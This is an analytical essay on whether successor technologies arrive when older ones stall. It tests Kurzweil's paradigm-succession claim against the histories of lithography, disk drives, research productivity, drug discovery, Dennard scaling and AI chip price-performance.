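ASML had working EUV machines long before they were useful. It delivered prototypes to two research centres in 2006 and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, but their light was too weak. With less light, each exposure takes longer and every chip costs more. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to process 125 wafers an hour. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, which turns them into a plasma much hotter than the surface of the Sun. VerWey quotes a speaker who predicted in 2005 that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV", which was a defensible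 view at the time.

Meanwhile, engineers extended the old method. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens the wavelength of 193-nanometre light to about 134 nanometres in the water. The industry had been developing a 157-nanometre light source as its next step, but no longer needed it. Chipmakers then began using several exposures to print a single layer of fine lines, placing each new set of lines between the previous ones. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation (a label that no longer describes any particular feature) takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV.

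The extra steps cost money and cause defects, but chips kept getting denser. The earlier calculation of a late successor's effect on a trend assumed that performance stays at the old ceiling until the successor arrives. In lithography the ceiling rose in the meantime, so a delay of more than a decade slowed the trend far less than calculated.

The old method's success also helped delay EUV. VerWey notes that improvements in the older light had made EUV less urgent by the early 2000s. If the older light had really stopped improving in 2005, chipmakers might have spent more on EUV and had it sooner. Nobody can tell how much sooner, since more money wouldn't have solved the light source problem immediately.

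### Disk drives

A disk drive stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. To fit more bits into the same area, engineers have to shrink the grains, but heat can flip a small grain at random. The average time before this happens is

τ = τ₀ · e^(KV/k_BT),

where V is the grain's volume, K measures how strongly its material holds a magnetic direction, k_BT is the thermal energy and τ₀ is about a billionth of a second. If the exponent is 40, the grain lasts about seven and a half years. Halving the grain's volume halves the exponent to 20, and the grain then flips after about half a second.

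In 1997 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that this effect would stop progress at around 36 billion bits per square inch. Laboratories passed that density within three years. In 2005 and 2006 manufacturers began selling drives in which the bits stand upright instead of lying flat, which allowed much higher densities. Japanese researchers had been working on this method since the 1970s, so a successor was ready roughly when the industry needed it.

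The next successor, heat-assisted magnetic recording, arrived late. Grains can be smaller if their material has a larger K, but the drive's writing head is then too weak to change their direction. Heat-assisted recording uses a laser to heat a spot to more than 400 °C for about a billionth of a second, which makes the grains easy to write, and they hold their direction firmly once they cool. Seagate, the American manufacturer that did most to develop the technology, reached a trillion bits per square inch in the laboratory in 2012 and said in 2013 that it expected to start selling such drives around 2016. It shipped a small number at the end of 2020 and began volume production in 2024. A major difficulty was making a heating element tens of nanometres wide that would survive years of use.

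A single disk inside a desktop drive held about 40 gigabytes in 2001 and a terabyte in 2011, doubling every 2.2 years. The next doubling took until 2020, as yearly growth fell from 38 per cent to 8 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, that is slightly less than a quarter of the earlier rate. The slowdown would have counted as a stall under a ten-year rule like the one proposed for a fair test if it had lasted one more year. The first heat-assisted drives made in volume put three terabytes on each disk, so growth between 2020 and 2024 rose to about a third of its 2001–2011 rate but had not yet returned to the trend.

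Buyers noticed the stall less than one might expect from these figures. Manufacturers filled drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air, so they could fit more and thinner disks in each drive. The largest drives grew from 4 terabytes in 2011 to 18 in mid-2020. Many customers also switched to flash memory, which costs more per byte but is much faster. A defender of Kurzweil could call flash the real successor, though it still had not replaced disks for cheap bulk storage when heat-assisted drives arrived.

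### Limits that cause their own slowdown

Disk drives also provided evidence for a different criticism of S-curves. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School studied disk drive components, including the heads that read and write data. Early heads were made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and engineers expected thin-film heads, made somewhat like computer chips, to replace them. IBM introduced thin-film heads in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite for years longer and reached much higher recording densities with it than the companies that had switched early.

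There was therefore no single density at which ferrite heads stopped improving. A company that believed ferrite was near its limit moved its engineers to thin film, and its ferrite heads then stopped improving. In Henderson's account of Christensen's point, such predictions became self-fulfilling because they changed where companies put their resources.

This makes it harder to test whether successors arrive when they are needed. If engineers abandon a technology because a promising successor exists, the successor will seem to have arrived just as the old technology stalled, even though it caused the stall. The prediction that optical lithography would stall did not fulfil itself, because enough companies kept working on lenses and resists while others spent their money on X-rays.

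### How supporting technologies set the timing

Christensen and Henderson mainly explain why old technologies last longer than people expect. Adner and Kapoor also ask why new ones are slow to become useful. They distinguish a technology's performance in development from its performance in use, which also depends on what the customer has to combine with it. Even an excellent lithography machine needs masks and a resist that responds properly to its light, just as an electric car needs charging points.

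They examined all ten new kinds of lithography equipment that reached the market between 1972 and 2009. For each one, they counted articles in a trade journal about problems with its masks and resists, and measured how much the older equipment improved after the new kind went on sale. They then recorded how long the new equipment took to overtake the old in yearly sales.

| Problems with masks and resists | Room to improve the old equipment | New equipment | Time to overtake |
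|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Four kinds, including 193-nanometre light with water | 3 years on average |
| Few | Much | 365-nanometre light | 7 years |
| Many | Little | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |
| Many | Much | 248-, 193- and 157-nanometre light | More than 11 years; never for 157 |

For example, manufacturers started selling 248-nanometre machines in 1988, but existing resists didn't absorb enough of the new light to react properly. Chemists had to develop a new type in which each bit of absorbed light sets off many reactions. The number of conference papers about this problem peaked in 1994, and sales of the machines rose rapidly as the number declined. Meanwhile, improved masks had allowed the older 365-nanometre machines to print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, so the new machines had to beat stronger competition than at launch.

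This explains the past convincingly, but it would be harder to use as a forecast. Adner and Kapoor measure the old equipment's room to improve by how much it later improved, which nobody could have known at the launch. They acknowledge this and answer that the experts they interviewed agreed about where the bottlenecks had been, but those interviews also took place afterwards. Their count of articles includes some from the five years after each launch. The table also divides ten cases among four categories, one of which contains a single case.

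Adner and Kapoor's framework is perhaps most useful for ruling out early dates for a transition, because a new system can't take off until its slowest part is ready. They give the example of hydrogen cars, which need a network of filling stations, so a breakthrough in fuel cells alone would not put many of the cars on the road.

As with Kurzweil's paradigms, the number of handovers depends on where one draws the boundaries between technologies. Henderson treats optical lithography as a single technology that kept improving past its predicted limits. Adner and Kapoor divide the same history into eight generations, several of which replaced their predecessors promptly.

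### The roadmap

A chemical company has little reason to develop a resist for a new kind of light unless other companies will have the machines and masks ready at the same time. From the early 1990s the semiconductor industry addressed this problem with a published roadmap, first for the United States and later worldwide. It listed the feature sizes chipmakers wanted in each future year and the equipment and materials they would need. Suppliers could all aim for the same date, and everyone could see which requirements had no known solution.

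The roadmap also helped when a successor was late. In 1991 its compilers expected 248-nanometre light to reach its limit in 1996, at features of 250 nanometres, and 193-nanometre machines to take over. When problems with resists delayed those machines, the 1997 edition moved the older light's limit to 150 nanometres, and the 1999 edition moved it to 130 nanometres in 2001. Companies shifted their research accordingly and reached 130 nanometres that year. Adner and Kapoor call this a "last resort" effort. They contrast it with what they describe as a last gasp, Canon's decision to keep improving an older type of machine while Nikon sold the newer type. Research meant for new technologies also improved old ones, as when work on lenses for 157-nanometre light led to better lenses for 193-nanometre light.

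The industry thus helped its new technologies arrive on time. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC even put $6 billion into ASML, because they all depended on the same machine. This coordination fits Kurzweil's remark that pressure to find a new paradigm grows as people see the old one ending. But it also makes the regular progress of chips weak evidence about technologies whose makers don't coordinate.

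Industries that coordinated their plans still missed some of their target dates. Resor recalls a roadmap that "didn't last long", in which optical lithography would end with features of 0.13 micrometres and one of four rivals would take over. Disk-drive makers also had a research consortium, which published a roadmap in 2014 leading to 100-terabyte drives in 2025, but the largest drive in 2025 held 36 terabytes.

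### Signs visible in advance

The cases that went wrong, like those that went right, had the things a forecaster might look for: a working prototype, several rival candidates in case one failed, and a well-funded programme.

| Candidate | Working version | Rival candidates | Main backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | Magnetic switches | Bell Laboratories | In computers by 1956 |
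| Jet engine | 1937 | Rockets | British and German governments | In service in 1944 |
| X-ray lithography | On sale from 1978 | Electron and ion beams | IBM and others | Never widely used |
| Thin-film solar | On sale from about 1980 | Several materials | Governments and investors | A few per cent of the market |
| EUV lithography | First images in 1986, full machine in 2006 | Three other methods | Intel, ASML, governments | 2019, after targets of 2004 to 2009 |
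| Heat-assisted recording | By 2012 | Microwave-assisted recording, patterned disks | Seagate and others | 2024, after a target of 2016 |

Having several rival candidates gives some protection against one failing, but a forecaster still has to work out which will succeed. VerWey reports that in 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the likely successors to optical lithography, behind X-rays, electron projection and ion projection. Prototypes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they often leave out the hardest requirement. Electron beams could draw fine enough lines in 1960 but were too slow. The heat-assisted drives of 2012 were dense enough but had not yet been shown to last.

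An early market looks like a more promising sign. Hearing-aid makers bought transistors despite their high prices, and air forces bought jet engines that wore out after a few dozen hours of flight. These customers paid for improvements long before the new technology was good enough for everyone else. EUV machines and heat-assisted drives had hardly any such market, since they were worth buying only once they could compete in mass production. Thin-film cells had an early market in pocket calculators but still lost the main one. An early market may help a successor mature, but it can't stop the old technology from improving.

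This explanation is easy to come up with once the outcomes are known. Two of the six candidates arrived on time. An irrelevant feature present in exactly two of the six, chosen at random, would match those two with a probability of 1 in 15. Someone who tried ten such features, unrelated to each other, would have about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases also aren't independent, because X-ray and EUV lithography competed with the same older technology in the same industry. And historians write about transistors and jets because they succeeded, so even the proportion of successors that arrived on time in such a list means very little.

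## What it costs to keep a trend going

Chipmakers kept optical lithography going long past its predicted end, but they had to spend more and more to do it. A trend may continue because each successor makes further progress easier, or because people keep increasing the effort they put into it. In the second case, the trend lasts only as long as someone is willing to pay for the increases.

### Eighteen times the research

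Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined the role of effort with a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep performance growing exponentially, but if it falls, maintaining that growth takes more and more researchers.

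In the earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) examine Moore's law. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows at a logarithmic rate of about 35 per cent a year, which they treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, although some of it was spent on equipment.

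The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It halved about every ten years. If it hadn't fallen, the researchers of 2014 would have doubled the number of transistors on a chip every six weeks.

The factor of 18 depends on which spending is counted. Many chip companies also do other research, and when Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's budget by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the factor fell to 8. A broader measure gave 26. Intel's research alone grew about 350-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so the increase mostly reflects the rise of one company. Research productivity falls under all of these measures, and it still falls after allowing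 for duplicated work among researchers, though by 5.1 per cent a year instead of 6.8.

The chip industry's diminishing returns were actually mild. Bloom and colleagues describe them with the equation

growth rate = αA^(−β) · S,

where A is the level of performance, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. For chips β is about 0.2, and for the productivity of the whole American economy it is about 3.4. Each doubling of the number of transistors therefore raised the effort needed to keep the same growth rate by about 15 per cent, whereas each doubling of economy-wide productivity raised it more than tenfold. Chips needed so much extra research because they went through more than 20 doublings.

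This is the earlier equation for knowledge and research spending in another form, with p equal to 1 − β. As a rough estimate, if the chip industry had frozen its research effort in 2014, growth would have fallen from 35 per cent a year to about 21 per cent after ten years and 15 per cent after twenty, at which point transistor counts would be doubling every 4.8 years. That is a serious slowdown, but not a stall by the standard proposed earlier for a fair test. The equation contains no ceilings, so it can't show what happens when a technology reaches one.

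### Do new lines of research restore the returns?

Kurzweil expects returns to fall within a single paradigm and the next paradigm to restore them, so falling returns in chips don't contradict him. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar idea for the whole economy, that research on each product yields less and less but people keep inventing new products.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" considers the extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from new ones. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, should then hold steady for the economy as a whole. The paper measures growth by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Research effort in the United States grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while growth in total factor productivity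 slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Semiconductors and the internet both arrived during this period, but neither restored research productivity to its 1930s level for long.

A milder version of the idea is that returns to research stay constant for each product, and total research grows only because the number of products does. Bloom and colleagues tested this on publicly traded American firms between 1980 and 2015, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough measure of new ideas. For the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, research effort rose by an average factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at only 12 per cent of them.

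The firm data are weaker evidence than the chip data. Sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Companies also tend to go public while young and growing quickly, so most would show slower growth and larger research budgets thirty years later even if ideas had not become scarcer.

Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that the whole increase in research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people looked for new ones as successfully as before. They consider this unlikely because no growth model they know of predicts it in an economy with a growing population. But the possibility matters more for paradigm succession than for growth theory. A small group at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, whereas a large industry later worked on shrinking it. In such a case, average research productivity could fall steeply even if finding a successor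 took no more research than before. The data don't separate the two kinds of research, so they can't show whether this happened.

Between 1969 and 2009, seed researchers added genetic modification to conventional breeding, and the effort devoted to better corn seed rose 23-fold. Yields still didn't grow any faster, and research productivity fell by a factor of 52. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces that factor to 12. On the same wider measure, research productivity for cotton rose slightly, an exception to the paper's claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere.

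Cancer research fits the succession view better. Its productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. In 1985, each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. A new line of research that opened up and then matured would produce this pattern, but the gain lasted only about a decade.

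### More patents, slower growth

Some critics reject the definition of "harder". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, percentage growth falls even though nobody has become worse at research. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for Kurzweil's claim, which is about exponential growth.

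A more recent paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), questions the evidence for the economy and for firms. It separates two steps that the accounting combines, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. The study matched patents to census records on American firms from 1977 to 2021. As in the earlier work, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

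Patents per dollar of research rose, and so did two measures meant to capture patent quality. Among publicly traded firms, however, simple patent counts per dollar fell. These firms' share of patents shrank from 63 to 55 per cent, so studies limited to them miss a growing part of American invention. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 per cent, its patents rose by about 2.6 per cent in the late 1970s and by 4.8 per cent in the 2010s.

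Fort and colleagues then looked at whether patents had stopped producing growth. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's saw its sales per worker grow 1.2 points more between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points more between 2012 and 2017. But growth not explained by patents, firm size or age declined after the early 1990s. Possible reasons include regulation, weaker competition and less benefit from other firms' ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests another, that ideas have become harder to sell.

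These results conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the titles imply. The second step relates a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more for 10 per cent growth, but one with 1,000 needs 100 more. Each patent can therefore contribute less to percentage growth even if the measured link between patent growth and firm growth stays as strong. Fort and colleagues note that more patents per dollar don't necessarily mean faster growth in ideas. Patent counts also leave out trade secrets and can shift when patent offices change their standards.

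This dispute leaves the chip result largely unaffected, because that result measures progress by transistor counts rather than patents or sales. The patent data do give the succession view some support, though. Highly original patents surged with personal computers and the internet, fell steeply, and later began to recover. Fort and colleagues think this shows that a new field can bring a temporary burst of ideas.

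### Growth by addition

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon doubts that productivity ever grew exponentially for long. He sets American total factor productivity at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That increase was 2.45 per cent of the 1947 level but only about 0.9 per cent of the 2019 level. If productivity grows linearly, the common complaint that its growth has slowed would come from comparing it with an exponential curve.

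He fitted both models to the years 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast the next 36 years. They fitted the early period about equally well, but the straight line's forecasts were good, while the exponential curve's were much too high. In data for 23 countries going back to 1890, the exponential model's errors at a ten-year horizon were 30 to 60 per cent larger than the linear model's. Even in his account, income per person doesn't follow a straight line. Its yearly gains keep growing because higher productivity also leads people to accumulate more capital.

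The size of the yearly addition changes very rarely. In the American data since 1890, Philippon finds one break, around 1930, which he links to the widespread use of electricity. In British income per person he finds two breaks, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. The yearly additions were larger after each break.

This is a kind of succession at the broadest level, but much slower than Kurzweil's. Long-run growth can stay roughly exponential only if each break raises the yearly addition in proportion to the level already reached, and the next break comes before the growth rate has fallen very far. The breaks are a century or more apart, and percentage growth keeps falling between them. On these figures, it has more than halved since 1947.

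Computers didn't cause a break, partly because a technology affects total productivity roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If computing accounts for 2 per cent of the economy and its price halves in a year, the direct gain is only about 1 per cent. One function can therefore improve exponentially while overall growth is much slower, so its trend isn't evidence of exponential growth across technology as a whole.

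Philippon's evidence from earlier centuries is weaker than his evidence from postwar forecasts. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can approximate an exponential curve, so the comparison over centuries depends on how many changes of slope one allows. In a later version of the paper, Philippon (2023) reports that a Bayesian test favours the additive model even when that model is given a lower prior probability. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same long history. It argues that because growth has mostly accelerated over the very long run, better methods and more researchers must usually have outpaced the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

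Even if he is right that growth is additive, returns to research have not been constant. The yearly additions have stayed about the same since the 1930s while research effort grew 23-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher has fallen too.

### Eroom's law

In drug discovery, new methods kept arriving, but each research dollar produced fewer new drugs. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012). The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly 80-fold by 2010.

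Meanwhile, the tools of drug research improved. Scannell and colleagues report that combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related molecules at once, raised the number of compounds a chemist could produce in a year perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. Automated screening cut the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein about tenfold. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. None of these measures tracks whether the research produces medicines that work, which is what patients and drug companies want, even though a chart of any of them would look like a successful succession of technologies.

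Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations. Regulators had become more cautious, companies had responded to competition by adding staff and projects, and a new drug had to improve on all the existing ones, many of which had become cheap generics. This last problem has no close parallel in computing, where people still want faster machines even when their old ones are fast.

They also suspected that companies had put too much faith in testing large numbers of compounds. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) later supported this with a mathematical model. When a laboratory test only loosely predicts a compound's effect in people, a fall of 0.1 in the correlation between the two can cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of compounds tested. A new method that speeds up one stage of research therefore does little for the whole process if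 the main difficulty lies at another stage.

The decline seems to have ended around 2010. Bloom and colleagues, who adjust spending for wages, find that research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of that level by 2014. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) also found more new drugs per dollar after 2010. It credited better genetic evidence about the causes of disease, earlier decisions to drop weak candidates, and a move towards rare diseases. The Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2005 to 2009 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024.

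It is unclear how much of this recovery is real. A drug for a rare disease counts as much as one for heart disease, although it usually helps far fewer people and needs smaller trials. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug to market at large companies rose from about $1.2 billion in 2010 to $2.2 billion in 2024, or by about 30 per cent after inflation. Its sample also grew over that period, from 12 companies to 20. On that evidence, costs have risen more slowly than before but haven't fallen.

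Eroom's law is strong evidence against the idea that new methods reliably restore a trend, since sixty years of them didn't stop the decline in drugs per dollar. It is weaker evidence about whether a new technology takes over when an old one stalls, because drugs per dollar depends on regulation and the standard set by older medicines as well as on discovery.

### The price of a chip factory

Research is only part of the cost of continuing Moore's law. An advanced chip factory cost about $3 billion in 2004, and industry estimates for the most advanced factories of around 2022 were nearer $20 billion, which implies that the cost doubled every six or seven years. Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 estimate that it doubles every three years. At that rate, a factory opening in 2022 would have cost about $190 billion.

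Even this slower rise was hard to finance. The cost of a factory grew nearly sevenfold over those 18 years, while worldwide chip sales grew only 2.7-fold, from $213 billion to $574 billion. The cost of one advanced factory therefore rose from 1.4 per cent of the industry's yearly sales to about 3.5 per cent. The new factories also produced far more transistors, so the cost of each transistor could fall even as factories became more expensive. But most companies dropped out, and the number making the most advanced chips fell from more than twenty at the start of the century to three by 2020 (TSMC, Samsung and Intel). The industry can't keep concentrating production in fewer companies for much longer.

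This shows that the trend needed rising investment, but not that more investment would have made it faster. Companies chose their budgets partly to keep up with Moore's law. Mollick (2006) describes how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the industry's roadmap set dates for meeting it. When a company spends whatever it takes to meet a target, spending rises because progress has become harder, and the rate of progress hardly changes. Measuring how spending affects that rate requires a case in which somebody changed the pace.

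### A change of pace in disk storage

Kevin Kelly, quoted in *On the inevitability of Moore's Law*, accepts that money or laws can change the rate of long-run technology trends to some degree. The rate did change for disk storage. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, the density of commercial drives rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 to a trillion in 2015, an average increase of 41 per cent a year. The museum gives the same figure for transistors on a processor between 1971 and 2015.

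The growth rate of hard-disk density varied widely around its average. It was about 30 per cent a year in the 1980s and about 60 per cent a year for most of the 1990s. Growth sped up after IBM put a new kind of reading head into a commercial drive in 1991. The head's electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, which lets it detect much smaller bits. Rivals had to adopt similar heads or fall behind, so IBM's choice of when to introduce the head raised the pace of the whole industry.

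IBM probably couldn't have set the slope just by deciding how much to spend. It changed the technology as well as the pace, and the money would have achieved much less if the new heads hadn't worked. The slowdown after 2011 also suggests that spending isn't enough, since it lasted until heat-assisted drives were ready even though Seagate kept paying for their development.

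## Computing since 2001: the claim tested on later data

Disk storage changed pace twice in about twenty years, so its long-run average would have misled anyone planning a decade ahead. Computing allows a more direct check, because Kurzweil published forecasts with numbers and dates in 2001.

### What Kurzweil predicted

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide and lithography could shrink them no further. He thought it "obvious" that the sixth paradigm would be circuits built in three dimensions instead of on flat chips. His main example was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms. He expected a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry to be a million times as powerful as the human brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, DNA and quantum computing.

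Kurzweil became more confident over the next few years. In his talk for Edge, he said that everyone now believed three-dimensional molecular computing was feasible and would arrive well before Moore's law ran out. His 2005 book, *The Singularity is Near*, has the heading "Nanotubes Are Still the Best Bet". Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube-based circuit to reach the market the following year.

He predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. His formula implies that price-performance would rise about 2.4-million-fold between 2001 and 2023, with the doubling time shrinking from 14 months to 11. From 2000 onwards, his figures assume the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary calculations on a Pentium. It is therefore fair to test his prediction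 on today's AI chips, where it is also most likely to hold.

The 2005 book gave a more cautious forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The 2001 formula reaches that level around the start of 2026.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

For thirty years, transistors got faster and used less energy as they shrank. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains their rule, now called Dennard scaling.

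Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor k. In practice k was about 1.4 for each new generation of chips. Each logic gate (a small circuit of a few transistors) then takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space, and each switches k times as fast. The energy needed for one switch is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the gate's wiring has to hold. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and V² by k², so the energy falls by k³. The heat produced per unit of area changes by

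k² (gates) × 1/k³ (energy per switch) × k (switches per second) = 1.

A new generation of chips could therefore have twice as many gates, run them 1.4 times as fast, and produce no more heat. If the voltage can't fall, the energy per switch drops only by a factor of k, and the heat rises by a factor of k².

| Change per generation, with k = 1.4 | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
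| Gates per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Heat per unit of area, at the higher clock speed | No change | × 2 |
| Heat per unit of area, at the old clock speed | ÷ 1.4 | × 1.4 |

Chip voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1 volt, then almost stopped falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but a small current leaks through even below that threshold. The leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold. That figure depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes a second limit, which is that the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers switched to an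 insulator based on hafnium, which solved that problem but did not lower the voltage.

Designers had made the heat problem worse by doubling clock speeds with each generation instead of raising them by a factor of 1.4. They did this by splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps. By the early 2000s the hottest processors gave off close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the physical limit for air cooling.

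Clock speeds therefore stalled abruptly. Desktop processors had gone from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. Rieber notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected clock speeds to 2016 from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap, and that actual speeds fell far short.

Energy efficiency also improved more slowly. A speaker in a talk published by insideHPC said that each generation used to multiply performance per watt by 2.8, but now multiplied it by about 1.3. Those figures are close to what the table implies for energy per switch. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* estimates that performance per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but only every 2.5 years by 2015.

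### What kept performance growing

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra transistors to build several processors, or cores, instead of a single faster one. Power is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If a designer lowers both by 20 per cent, a core uses about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores then do 1.6 times the work of the original with about the same power.

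Adding cores helps only if programmers can divide the work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster. The National Research Council also warned in 2011 that chips with many cores would reach a power limit of their own within a few years.

Graphics processors take the same idea much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, explains that such specialised designs won because they use less of their energy on determining the next operation and do more arithmetic each time they fetch data from memory. Computer games created the market for these chips, and researchers later found that neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic.

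Neural networks also tolerate rounding errors, so designers could use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two whole numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so an 8-bit multiplier takes up about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law* reports on a talk by Bill Dally of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors and AI chips. Dally said that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models had increased 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, and 2 to skipping multiplications by zero. He attributed only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing, which had driven the whole trend in Dennard's time.

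Transistors also changed shape. In 2012 Intel introduced a transistor with a raised channel and a gate wrapped around three of its sides. This design controls the current better and reduces leakage. The Lifeboat Foundation counts it as a small step towards three-dimensional circuits, but the transistors still sat in a single layer.

Memory chips did become properly three-dimensional. Flash memory now has more than 200 layers of storage cells, and AI chips sit beside stacks of about a dozen memory chips joined by vertical connections. Even so, memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. An Epoch AI report reproduced on the Longterm Wiki finds that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI hardware doubled about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. After ten years at those rates, a chip can do 20 times as many calculations per second but has less than six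 times the memory capacity and bandwidth.

### Sixth paradigm or late fifth?

The investor Steve Jurvetson maintains an updated version of Kurzweil's chart. In *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), he noted that the seven newest records belonged to Nvidia graphics processors, after ordinary processors had led for thirty years. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) adds a further shift to chips designed specifically for neural networks. Jurvetson describes both shifts as transitions within the integrated circuit era.

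That classification seems right. A graphics processor uses the same silicon transistors as an ordinary one, and the same factories can make both with the same lithography machines. The fair test proposed earlier requires a successor to rely on a different physical principle, and a graphics processor doesn't. Counting it as a new paradigm would also mean recounting past paradigms. In the mid-1980s, designers ran into an earlier heat problem and moved to circuits that draw power almost only while switching. The National Research Council says this cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30, yet it isn't counted among Kurzweil's paradigms.

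In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects new technologies to succeed transistors once transistors reach their physical limits. He doesn't claim that this succession has happened yet.

Nanotubes have made progress, but only in laboratories. In 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion silicon transistors.

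A three-dimensional processor also wouldn't solve the heat problem by itself. Ten stacked layers of the same circuits produce ten times the heat, which has to escape through much the same surface. The new switches would need to use far less energy, but the National Research Council points out that many of the proposed replacements control electrons with the same kind of energy barrier as today's transistors. They would face power limits too. This weakens the argument from a long list of candidates, since several of them could fail for the same reason.

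### How fast price-performance grew

Estimates of how fast computing performance per dollar has grown since 2001 vary widely. The last column of the table shows how much it would grow in twenty years at each rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 forecast | Neural-network calculations | About 1 year | 1,000,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's 2024 chart | Best machine of its time, 2005–2023 | 1.3 years | 33,000-fold |
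| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 3,500-fold |
| Epoch AI's earlier report | AI hardware with a fixed number format | 2.1 years | 740-fold |
| AI Impacts | Graphics processors, to 2017 | 3 to 4.8 years | 18- to 100-fold |
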